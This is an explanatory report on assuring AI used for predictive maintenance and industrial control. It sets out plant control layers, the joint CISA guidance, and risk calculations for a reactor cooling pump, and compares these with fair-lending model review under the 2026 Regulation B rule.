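# Assuring AI for predictive maintenance and industrial control: safety and security where fairness is not the main test

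## What industrial AI does and where it sits in a plant

Industrial artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from a plant's measurements to forecast when machines will fail or, in some plants, to adjust the process itself. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) reports forecasting software in use on assembly-line robots, wind-turbine gearboxes and the cooling systems of large computing centres. Assurance means showing that such a system is safe and secure enough for its intended use. How much assurance a system needs depends on what it connects to and what it can change, both of which depend on the plant's layout.

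Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) to building controls and transport systems as well as to factories. A wrong result in an OT system can cause a physical action, such as opening a valve, whereas in an office system it usually produces a wrong record.

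### One pump, from the sensor upwards

Consider a pump that sends cooling water to a chemical reactor. A vibration sensor sits on the housing of its bearing, and other sensors measure flow, pressure and temperature. Their signals go to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. (Many plants send the raw vibration signal to a dedicated monitor instead, because it changes faster than a PLC usually reads. The route upwards is much the same.)

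The PLC holds a set point, which is a target value, such as 40 litres of water a second. It compares the measured flow with the set point and speeds the motor up or slows it down. The sensor, the controller and the motor drive together form a control loop.

Supervisory control sits above the PLC and is the software that watches and coordinates many controllers. A single site typically uses a distributed control system, while assets spread over a region, such as pipelines or a water network, use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Operators see the pump on a screen called the human-machine interface, where they can also change the set point. The readings also go to a data historian, the plant's long-term archive. The maintenance office, on the company's business network, uses that archive to decide which bearing to order and when to stop the pump.

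A safety instrumented system sits outside this chain. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. If the pump fails and the reactor overheats, this system shuts off the feed of chemicals, whatever the PLC is doing. NIST notes that engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of ordinary control cannot disable it. Some newer designs let the control and safety systems exchange data, but the safety system must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511. Each safety function has a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail.

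### The Purdue levels and the joint guidance

The usual map of this equipment is the Purdue model, which sorts it into levels from the machinery at the bottom to the business network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, uses the same model to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

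| Purdue level | What sits there | The pump | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensor, motor | A source of data for training models and spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that holds the flow set point | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
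| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | The operator's display | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | The data archive | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | The maintenance office | Workflow optimisation; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

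The agencies describe these uses as "established and potential", so the table shows where AI could be used but doesn't count actual deployments. They say predictive machine-learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the plant has exported.

The levels also determine which systems may connect to each other. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a computer in the maintenance office at level 4 should not connect directly to the PLC at level 1. It reads the pump's history from level 3 instead, preferably through a buffer network between levels 3 and 4. CISA and its partners add that the plant should push data out to an AI system without giving that system standing access into the plant.

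The guidance has four principles. Owners and operators should:

- understand AI, including its particular risks and the ways staff can come to rely on it too much
- consider whether AI suits the OT task at all, or whether an established tool would do
- establish governance and assurance, with testing outside production first
- embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that the plant can fall back to ordinary automation or manual control.

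According to its closing disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty. The acknowledgements list one large operator, BP, along with unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations and several firms that sell network or security products. This may help explain why the guidance covers connections and access more fully than how to measure a predictor's accuracy. The agencies leave out fairness, bias and ethics and refer readers elsewhere for those subjects. NSA (2025), in its release on the guidance, summarised the second principle as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

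The guidance remains a current reference. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, a news report of October 2026, lists it beside newer federal advice on OT security. The same report mentions an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs US executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change may confuse readers, but the new term covers the same technologies.

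### From vibration to a forecast

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when data indicate that it is approaching failure. The older alternatives are to wait for a breakdown or to service the machine at fixed intervals. Waiting takes little planning and makes sense for equipment that the plant can do without for a day. Servicing at fixed intervals prevents many breakdowns but discards parts that could have been used for longer. Jamshidi and colleagues put maintenance at 15 to 60 per cent of the cost of goods produced, depending on the industry. They also list the costs of prediction, chiefly sensors, IT and people who can interpret the results.

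A model for the pump needs two kinds of data. Condition data are measurements such as vibration, sound, oil analysis, temperature and pressure. Event data are records of breakdowns and repairs. The model cannot learn from condition data alone, because a vibration trace does not show when the bearing failed.

The software first cuts the signal into overlapping stretches, called sliding windows, and computes a few features from each. A common feature for vibration is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the squared readings. A worn bearing tends to raise this value.

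Next comes the label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time or number of cycles before the machine fails. If T is the moment of failure and t is now, then

RUL(t) = T − t.

Suppose an earlier pump of the same type failed on day 100. The window that ends on day 60 gets the label 40 days, and the window that ends on day 80 gets 20 days. A regression model, which predicts a quantity, learns to estimate those numbers from the features. A classification model learns a yes-or-no answer instead. With a horizon of 30 days, the day-60 window gets "no" and the day-80 window gets "yes". For a new pump the model then estimates

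P(T ≤ t + 30 | features up to t, still running at t),

the probability of failure within 30 days given what the sensors have recorded so far.

The RUL estimate is the more common output in the research that Jamshidi and colleagues reviewed. It suits a planner who can choose any date, while the probability suits one who has a fixed decision to make, such as whether to open the pump during next month's shutdown. Some systems instead forecast the sensor readings and raise a warning if the forecast crosses a set threshold.

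A few models extend the calculation to the maintenance decision. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a bearing model from 2002 in which each new vibration sample updates a probability distribution over the bearing's remaining life. A formula then compares the cost of replacing the bearing early with the cost of running it to failure.

CISA and its partners work through a case of this type, a fictional industrial generator. The system is meant to detect potential failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25 per cent, lower maintenance costs by 15 per cent and raise overall equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. These targets are invented, so they are not evidence of what such systems achieve. The only risk listed is premature replacement. CISA and its partners require reliable detection but do not spell out the consequences of a missed failure, meaning one that the model did not flag in time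 to act. That omission may be tolerable for a generator, but it would be a serious gap for a pump that cools a reactor.

### How closed-loop control differs

In closed-loop control, the output changes the process directly and the result returns as input. The PLC on the pump does this without any AI. In the simplest form, it computes the error, e = r − y, where r is the set point and y is the measured flow, changes the motor speed in proportion to e, and measures the flow again. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

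Loops can also nest. A supervisory controller might monitor the reactor's temperature and raise the pump's flow set point when the reactor runs hot. AI that steers a process often takes this outer position, choosing the set point while a conventional PLC runs the fast inner loop.

A maintenance forecast affects the motor only through people. It goes into a planner's queue, and a fitter may look at the bearing days later. If the forecast is wrong, someone usually has time to check it with a hand-held vibration meter. In a control system, a bad set point reaches the process on the next cycle, and the disturbance it causes returns to the model as new input, possibly of a kind absent from its training data. A recommendation that arrives ten seconds late is still useful, but a control command may not be.

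### Four degrees of authority

The AI's authority to act on its output matters more to an assessor than its type of model. This authority has four degrees.

At the lowest level, the AI reports a condition, such as abnormal vibration on a pump. At the next level, it recommends a repair, such as replacing a bearing within three weeks. Both uses are advisory, meaning that a person decides what to do. The typical errors are missed failures and false alarms. CISA and its partners advise plants to handle such recommendations through their existing change-management process.

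At the third degree, the AI changes a set point, which puts it inside the control loop. The agencies urge caution here because problems can escalate before operators notice them. One defence is a run-time guard, a simple, separately checked program that replaces any AI command that would take the process outside its safe range.

At the fourth degree the AI performs a safety function, meaning its output decides whether the plant goes to a safe state. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, but they are less definite about other machine learning. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and warn that it may fail to meet safety certification, yet their list of uses for small models at level 1 includes maintaining a known safe state. An owner who relies on that entry would be close to the fourth degree, and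 should determine whether the model performs a safety function before buying it.

The guidance starts from a broad legal definition of AI and classes some conventional safety instrumented systems, which follow fixed rules, as "non-machine-learning-based AI systems". A vendor that claims to have AI in a safety system may therefore be describing one of these conventional systems.

An AI system's Purdue level does not determine how much control it has over the plant. An anomaly detector inside the PLC, one step from the motor, may only light a lamp, while a service in a remote data centre may write set points. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a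 safe one* (2026). Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26 per cent could do so.

These percentages are a rough guide, because respondents were describing their own systems and the security vendor OPSWAT helped present the results. SANS's explanation for the "don't know" answers, as reported by Help Net Security, is that an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor each supply a part, and none of them documents whether the whole system can send commands. An assessor may have to trace the connection and test it to establish the system's degree of authority.

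### Safety, security and the order of priorities

The agencies quote NIST's definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, damage to equipment or property, or harm to the environment. Functional safety is the part that depends on a protective system acting correctly when needed, and "safety" in the guidance has this narrower meaning. Security means protecting information and systems so that they stay confidential, unaltered and available.

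If a model misses the signs of a failing bearing and the bearing seizes, that is a safety problem if the reactor then overheats. An intruder who alters the vibration readings creates a security problem, and may also cause the bearing to seize. Safety engineers have traditionally worked with the rates at which parts fail by chance, but an intruder can choose the worst moment to cause a failure.

Office security tends to prioritize confidentiality and integrity (the assurance that nobody has altered the data). In OT, according to NIST, integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality, and safety comes before all three. If a stranger copies an hour of the pump's flow readings, the reactor keeps running, but if the PLC stops, the reactor loses its cooling water. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable, which rules out some common office practices, such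 as a login control that delays an operator in an emergency.

The same priority slows change. Plants often plan outages days or weeks ahead, test software updates with the vendor before installing them, and keep components for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in an office. A predictor that its supplier wants to retrain every week is hard to accommodate on that schedule.

Confidentiality still matters for some data. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Flow and pressure readings normally stop being useful quickly, but once a supplier has trained a model on them, traces may remain in the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

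## How lending models are assured and how the industrial task differs

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender uses the estimate to approve, refuse or price the loan. In the United States, assurance of these models has centred on discrimination, because the decision affects an identifiable person and federal law has prohibited discrimination against groups of credit applicants since 1974. Some of the tests used on a bank's models also work in an industrial plant, but others have nothing to measure there.

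The law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies it through rules called Regulation B. The bureau changed those rules in 2026, so a reviewer has to know both the new federal position and the older method, which other laws still require for many loans.

### Checking the inputs

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to decide on unsecured personal loans. The reviewer starts by comparing the model's inputs with the characteristics that ECOA protects. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists these as race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the past exercise of certain consumer-credit rights. A lender may still use age, within limits, in a statistically sound scoring system.

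Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, such as deducting points for being unmarried. It is harder to spot when a model uses a proxy, a neutral input that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode in a segregated city. One test is to measure how well each input predicts an applicant's group and how well it predicts repayment. An input that predicts the group well but repayment badly is hard to defend.

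The reviewer needs to know each applicant's group to run that test, but the lender often doesn't have this information. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally restricts lenders from asking about race. Many lenders instead estimate it from surname and address, and use the estimate only to check the model. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that lenders may continue to do this. It declined, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation.

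### Comparing approval rates

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Until July 2026, the official commentary to Regulation B described an "effects test" for judging it. The reviewer asked whether a practice fell more heavily on a protected group and, if so, whether it met a legitimate business need. If it did, the reviewer then asked whether the lender could reasonably meet that need equally well with less disparate impact.

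Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the invented lender. It approves 600 from the first group and 450 from the second. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio:

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75.

Reviewers often compare the result with 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark, which comes from employment law. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions, and even there a smaller gap can count as evidence.

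In lending, a ratio above 0.8 is no legal safe harbour, meaning that it does not protect the lender from liability. The effects test in Regulation B never contained a number. The ratio also has two weaknesses as a statistic:

- It ignores sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, 12 and 9 approvals also give 0.75, but chance could easily explain a difference of three people.
- It can hide a large gap in refusals. Approval rates of 98 and 90 per cent give a ratio of 0.92, although the second group's refusal rate is five times the first's.

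### Searching for a less discriminatory model

To find an alternative, the lender's analysts train many versions of the model, removing an input in one and changing its weight in another, and record each version's accuracy and approval rates. One version would approve 58 per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.84. That passes the four-fifths threshold, but under the effects test the lender still had to ask whether this version met its business need as well as the original did.

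Suppose the lender earns $500 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. Under the original model it made 1,050 loans, of which 42 defaulted, for a profit of $294,000. The alternative would approve 1,070 people. The lender refused at least 40 of them, all from the second group, so nobody knows whether those people would have repaid.

Assume the alternative changes as few decisions as possible, adding those 40 people and dropping 20 from the first group, one of whom defaulted. If 10 per cent of the 40 default, profit falls to $287,500, about 2 per cent below the original. If 30 per cent default, it falls to $243,500, about 17 per cent below. The lender would struggle to justify rejecting the alternative over the smaller fall but would have a reasonable argument for rejecting it over the larger one.

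The choice therefore depends on outcomes that the lender does not have. It can estimate them from approved applicants with similar records, but that assumes the two sets of people behave alike. It can buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although some will have borrowed nowhere. The most direct method is to approve a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse and accept the extra losses. (A machine that fitters repair before it breaks leaves a similar gap in the record.)

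### Giving reasons to refused applicants

Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

The official commentary describes a simple method for a points-based model. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant scored 20 points for card balances against an average of 60, 30 for length of credit history against 50, and 40 for steady income against 55. The shortfalls are 40, 20 and 15, so high card balances come first in the letter.

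More complex models make this harder, because one input's effect can depend on another, and different explanation methods can rank the same inputs differently. A reviewer can check a stated reason by changing that input and running the model again. If the score hardly moves, the reason is wrong. The letter also lets the applicant find a mistake the lender cannot see, such as a closed card that a credit bureau still lists as open.

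### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB published its final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule deletes the effects test from Regulation B and adds a statement that ECOA does not provide for one. The ban on disparate treatment remains. Lenders can still break the law by using neutral criteria as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected characteristic.

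The CFPB based its argument mainly on the wording of ECOA. Some US anti-discrimination laws refer to the results of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the bureau interprets as referring to the lender's reasons. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, but the CFPB considers those reports insufficient without support in the statute's text.

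The bureau also made policy and constitutional arguments. It was concerned that lenders who feared liability would adjust their policies by race or sex to even out results, which is itself unequal treatment. It added that the effects test could burden AI developers and so impair models that might widen access to credit. The president had already ordered agencies in April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

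Opponents submitted most of the roughly 64,500 comments. That figure shows how much opposition there was, but it has no bearing on what the statute means. Their legal arguments deserve more attention:

- The Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and Congress passed ECOA three years later.
- A Senate report of 1976 stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs* as a guide.
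- ECOA tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are not.

The CFPB replied to the last point that intent comes in degrees, including reckless disregard. The Fair Housing Act is harder for the bureau to deal with, because section 805(a), which covers home loans, has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau answers that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted. ECOA has no such exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not considered it, and the bureau accepts that the courts have the final decision. Appeals courts that recognised or assumed disparate-impact claims under ECOA did so without analysing its text, so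 their rulings are of little help.

The critics' practical argument applies most directly to AI. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points to opaque models that now advertise, approve and price credit. Intent may be impossible to prove with such models. If the invented lender's developers never considered race and training alone produced the 0.75 ratio, Regulation B no longer requires them to look for the version with a ratio of 0.84.

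The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. A lender may now target one group with advertisements that encourage them to apply, without being treated as discouraging everyone else. This affects models that choose who sees an offer.

### What still applies, and the lawsuit

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but according to NCLC, claims remain available because they rest on the Act and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

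State law may cover car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York for strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland wrote a discriminatory-effects standard into its fair-housing law in May 2026. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) therefore advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. A national lender would struggle to run one test for mortgages and another for each state, so many will probably keep testing for disparate impact.

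The new rule may not survive. On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, sued over it in the federal court in Washington. Rise Economy, another advocacy group, joined the suit, along with BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that analyse lending for discrimination. In its announcement, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) said the rule reversed 50 years of fair-lending protection.

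The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that the judge set 29 September 2026 as the deadline for their main motion and that written argument will run until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal. According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, the plaintiffs must also prove that the rule directly interfered with their core activities to have standing, meaning the right to sue. The Alliance argues that lenders will stop working with it on disparate impact now that Regulation B no longer mentions the concept.

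### Model-risk guidance

Fair-lending law deals with who gets credit, but banks also have to ask whether a model's numbers are right. For fifteen years their reviewers cited SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), dated 17 April 2026, replaced it. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same guidance.

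The three agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model. They expect more scrutiny where a model affects a large part of the business or serves an important purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. Validation has three parts:

- conceptual soundness: whether the design, data and assumptions make sense
- outcomes analysis: whether the model's outputs match what later happened
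- ongoing monitoring: whether performance holds up as customers, products and markets change.

The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which means review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. They suggest tests such as out-of-time testing, which checks the model on data from a later period than its training data. If a supplier withholds its code or data, the bank should still assess how the model works and monitor its results.

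This guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve writes that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act if poor model management causes unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and AI, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because both are changing too quickly.

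The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC plans to ask banks and others for information about AI, including the kinds the new guidance omits.

The three parts of validation would suit a pump model with hardly any change. The agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, provided that it sets limits and watches the results closely. A plant could do the same with an advisory forecast if the existing inspections continued, but it should not do so with a model that can move a valve, because the first serious error may be the accident that validation should have prevented.

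### Lending and industry compared

| Question | Lending | Industrial prediction and control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Applicants who lose credit or pay more; the lender, if loans fail | Workers, neighbours and the environment; the owner, through damage and lost production |
| What counts as an error? | Approving someone who defaults, refusing someone who would have repaid, or burdening one group without justification | A missed failure, a false alarm, or a command that takes the process outside its safe range |
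| How soon do outcomes appear? | Months or years after approval | Within seconds or minutes in a control loop; days to years for a maintenance forecast |
| How often do outcomes appear? | Often for approved loans; never for most refused applicants | Constantly for process readings; rarely for serious failures |
| Who can contest a result? | The applicant, with stated reasons; regulators and courts | Operators, fitters and engineers; people outside the plant usually only after an accident |
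| Is an adversary expected? | Yes, mainly applicants or criminals who falsify information for money | Yes, if an intruder can reach the system; the aim may be physical damage |
| What evidence persuades? | Results by group, a business justification, a search for alternatives, and tests on later loans | Analysis of hazards, tests with faulty sensors and unusual conditions, failure records, and proof that protection works without the AI |

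The largest difference for testing is that a plant has far fewer failures to test against than a lender has defaults. The invented lender had 42 defaults in 1,050 loans. A plant with 20 identical pumps, each failing about once in ten years, has about two failures a year, so it would take about 21 years to reach 42. By then the plant would probably have replaced the pumps. An industrial assessor therefore has to rely more on engineering knowledge, data from other sites and deliberate tests than a bank's reviewer does.

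A model's average performance also matters less in a plant than in lending. A lender can set interest rates to cover a known default rate, because its losses are numerous and each is small compared with the whole business, but a reactor's owner can't plan for explosions in the same way. The assessor therefore has to know which errors the model makes and whether something else would catch them.

Forecasts are easier to check in a plant than in lending, because a fitter can inspect the machine, whereas a lender cannot find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

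### Which lending tests have industrial counterparts

Comparing results by group carries over most directly from lending, with machine types and sites in place of groups of people. Suppose a company tests a model on 200 past failures at two sites, and the model predicts 180 of them in time, or 90 per cent. It caught 171 of 180 failures at the first site, or 95 per cent, but only 9 of 20 at the second, or 45 per cent, perhaps because the machines there are older or the sensors are placed differently. The overall figure mostly reflects the first site, so a manager at the second who relied on it would expect the model to catch twice as many failures as it does there.

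The search for an alternative also has an industrial counterpart. Suppose another version of the model catches 162 failures at the first site and 15 at the second. Its overall rate is lower, at 88.5 per cent. But if a missed failure at the second site does ten times as much harm, the weighted total of missed failures is 9 + (11 × 10) = 119 for the first version and 18 + (5 × 10) = 68 for the second, so the company should prefer the second. Comparing the sites is useful because it shows where the harm would fall, but no law requires them to have equal results, and making the model worse at the first site merely to close the gap would help nobody.

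Checking for proxies, which can be unlawful inputs in lending, is also useful in a plant because proxies make a model unreliable. For example, a model might learn to predict failure from the presence of a certain sensor because the company fitted that sensor only to its oldest machines. Its forecasts will then go wrong as soon as someone fits the same sensor to a new pump. Testing the model on a site that the developers left out of the training data can expose the problem.

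The explanation in a maintenance alert corresponds to the reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan. In both cases, a specific reason lets the person closest to the facts, the applicant or the fitter, find an error. For example, a fitter who is told "Vibration at the bearing has doubled since Monday" can measure the vibration, whereas "Failure likely within 30 days" gives the fitter little to check.

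The legal categories themselves do not apply to industrial equipment. A pump has no protected characteristics and is not wronged if the model treats it differently from another pump.

### Where fairness returns

Some industrial AI systems raise fairness questions. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners does not cover fairness, which is reasonable for the reactor pump but not for every system a plant or utility might buy. An assessor should check whether a system's output ranks or measures people or the places where they live, or allocates something among them. If it does, the tests used in lending are relevant.

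A water company might use AI to rank neighbourhoods for pipe replacement. This is nominally predictive maintenance, with buried pipes as the machines, but the model learns from leaks that residents reported. Suppose two districts each had 100 leaks last year, but residents reported 90 in the first and 45 in the second, where more people rent and fewer know whom to call. The model will rate the first district's risk at twice the second's, although the pipes are equally bad. The company then replaces pipes in the first district while the second continues to lose water.

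This error affects both accuracy and fairness, and better data would help with both. The company could compare reports with flow measurements, which don't depend on who telephones. But if it ranks pipes by the value of the property that a burst would damage, expensive districts will come first even when every forecast is correct. The company's managers have to decide whether that is acceptable, and they should record the decision as a choice about people. ECOA doesn't apply because nobody is asking for credit, so residents receive no letter of reasons and may never learn that a model set the order.

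Fairness also becomes a concern when a company uses maintenance data to monitor workers. A maintenance system usually records who did each repair and how long it took. If a manager starts using those records to rank fitters, the system becomes an employment tool without any change to its code. Older fitters might then score badly because the company gives them the most difficult machines. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under US employment law for both race and age, as the CFPB acknowledges in its rule, so the reviewer would need to compare results by group. The four-fifths benchmark would be relevant to that comparison because the agencies wrote it for employment decisions.

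In some systems, unequal accuracy is itself a physical hazard. Suppose a camera that stops a machine when a worker comes too close detects 99.9 per cent of approaches by one group of workers and 99 per cent by another, because the training images showed few people with the second group's skin tone or head covering. The ratio of the two detection rates is 0.99, far above four-fifths. But the camera misses one approach in 1,000 for the first group and one in 100 for the second, which is ten times the risk. An assessor should compare the miss rates and require the camera to meet the safety target for each group separately.

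## Deciding what a wrong output can cause and how much proof is needed

How much proof an industrial AI system needs depends on the worst physical result of a wrong output, and on whether anything else would prevent that result. A forecast that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough for ordering spare bearings, but not for deciding when to shut down a reactor. The assessor should therefore study the plant before evaluating the model's accuracy.

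ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety better known as TR 5469, repeats the main definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state for one specific hazardous event, such as a vessel bursting.

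### Five steps from a wrong output to the missing protection

The assessor should work through these steps in order:

1. State what the AI does and what it can change without a person's agreement.
2. List the ways in which its output can be wrong.
3. Trace each wrong output to a physical consequence.
4. Count the protections that would still work.
5. Compare the resulting accident rate with the target, and set the risk reduction that is still missing.

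For the pump that cools the reactor, the first step might read: "The model forecasts bearing failure up to 30 days ahead and sends a recommendation to the maintenance planner. It cannot write to the PLC." A statement such as "improves reliability" is useless because nobody could use it to identify a wrong output. The statement should also include what staff will stop doing once they have the model, such as a monthly check with a hand-held vibration meter.

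For the second step, many plants already use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP). A team takes each flow or signal and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to it. The same words work on a forecast:

| Wrong output | What could follow | What does not depend on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No warning before a failure | The bearing seizes, cooling stops and the reactor's pressure rises | The operator, the relief valve |
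| A warning that comes too late | The same, while the planner waits for parts | The operator, the relief valve |
| A warning about a healthy pump | A fitter opens the pump and may reassemble it badly | A test run after the repair |
| Frequent false alarms | Staff stop responding, perhaps to other alarms too | Automatic protection only |
| An old forecast that looks new | The planner postpones a repair because of last month's data | Fixed inspections |

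The fourth row is easy to overlook because the AI weakens a safety protection without having a safety role itself. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

The list should separate a wrong sensor from a wrong model, since the remedies differ. Recalibrating a vibration sensor will not help if the model was not trained on that type of bearing. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) makes this separation for a simulated convoy of vehicles that read speed-limit signs. Its risk model has one input for the classifier's answer, another for whether the image resembles the training data, and others for the quality of the sensors. The simulation gives no failure rates that a plant could use, but the separation is worth copying.

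### An overpressure case

The fourth and fifth steps need numbers. Suppose the cooling pump fails about once in ten years, or 0.1 initiating events a year. Each time, the reactor's pressure begins to rise. The operator should shut off the feed, but fails to do it in time on 1 occasion in 10. If the operator fails, a relief valve should open, but it fails 1 time in 100. The safety instrumented system is left out for now because the calculation will show what it has to achieve.

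The vessel bursts only if all three things go wrong:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. The owner's target is 1 in 100,000 a year, so a factor of ten is missing. The plant needs one more protection that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

Engineers call this layer-of-protection analysis. The target comes from outside the calculation. IEC 61508 treats a risk as tolerable if society accepts it in a given context, and British practice adds that the owner should reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). When the owner chooses among types of protection, good practice according to ISO/IEC is to put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. A vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the reaction can produce would make the rest of the calculation unnecessary, but on an existing plant that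 is usually too expensive, so the owner looks for a protective device.

### Why a second warning from the same sensor does not count

A supplier offers the owner an AI system that watches the reactor's pressure and warns the operator of an abnormal rise. The system misses 1 rise in 10. On paper, this closes the gap, since 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the protections fail independently, and the AI reads the same pressure sensor as the operator. Suppose that in 100 losses of cooling the operator fails 10 times, 4 times because the sensor reads low and 6 times because of distraction or a misjudgement. The AI receives the same low reading in the first 4 cases, so it can help only in the other 6. Even a warning that rescued all 6 would leave 4 failures in 100, whereas the target allows 1. The accident rate would be

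0.1 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00004 a year,

four times the target. The warning also depends on the same person, and an operator who was too busy to notice the pressure may be too busy to respond to another alarm.

The result is much worse if the sensor also feeds the control loop that regulates the pressure. A sensor stuck at a low reading then makes the controller raise the pressure, and hides the rise from both the operator and the AI. Only the relief valve is left to prevent an accident. If the sensor stuck this way 0.03 times a year, the accident rate would be 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 a year, or 30 times the target. An assessor who sees "operator" and "AI alarm" on separate lines of a worksheet should therefore ask for the wiring diagram to check whether they depend on the same sensor.

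The owner needs a separate pressure sensor, with its own logic, that closes the feed valve automatically. If it fails 1 time in 20, the accident rate falls to 0.000005, half the target. The assessor should still look for anything the new sensor shares with the other layers, including the power supply, the small pipe that connects each sensor to the vessel, and the technician who calibrates both sensors.

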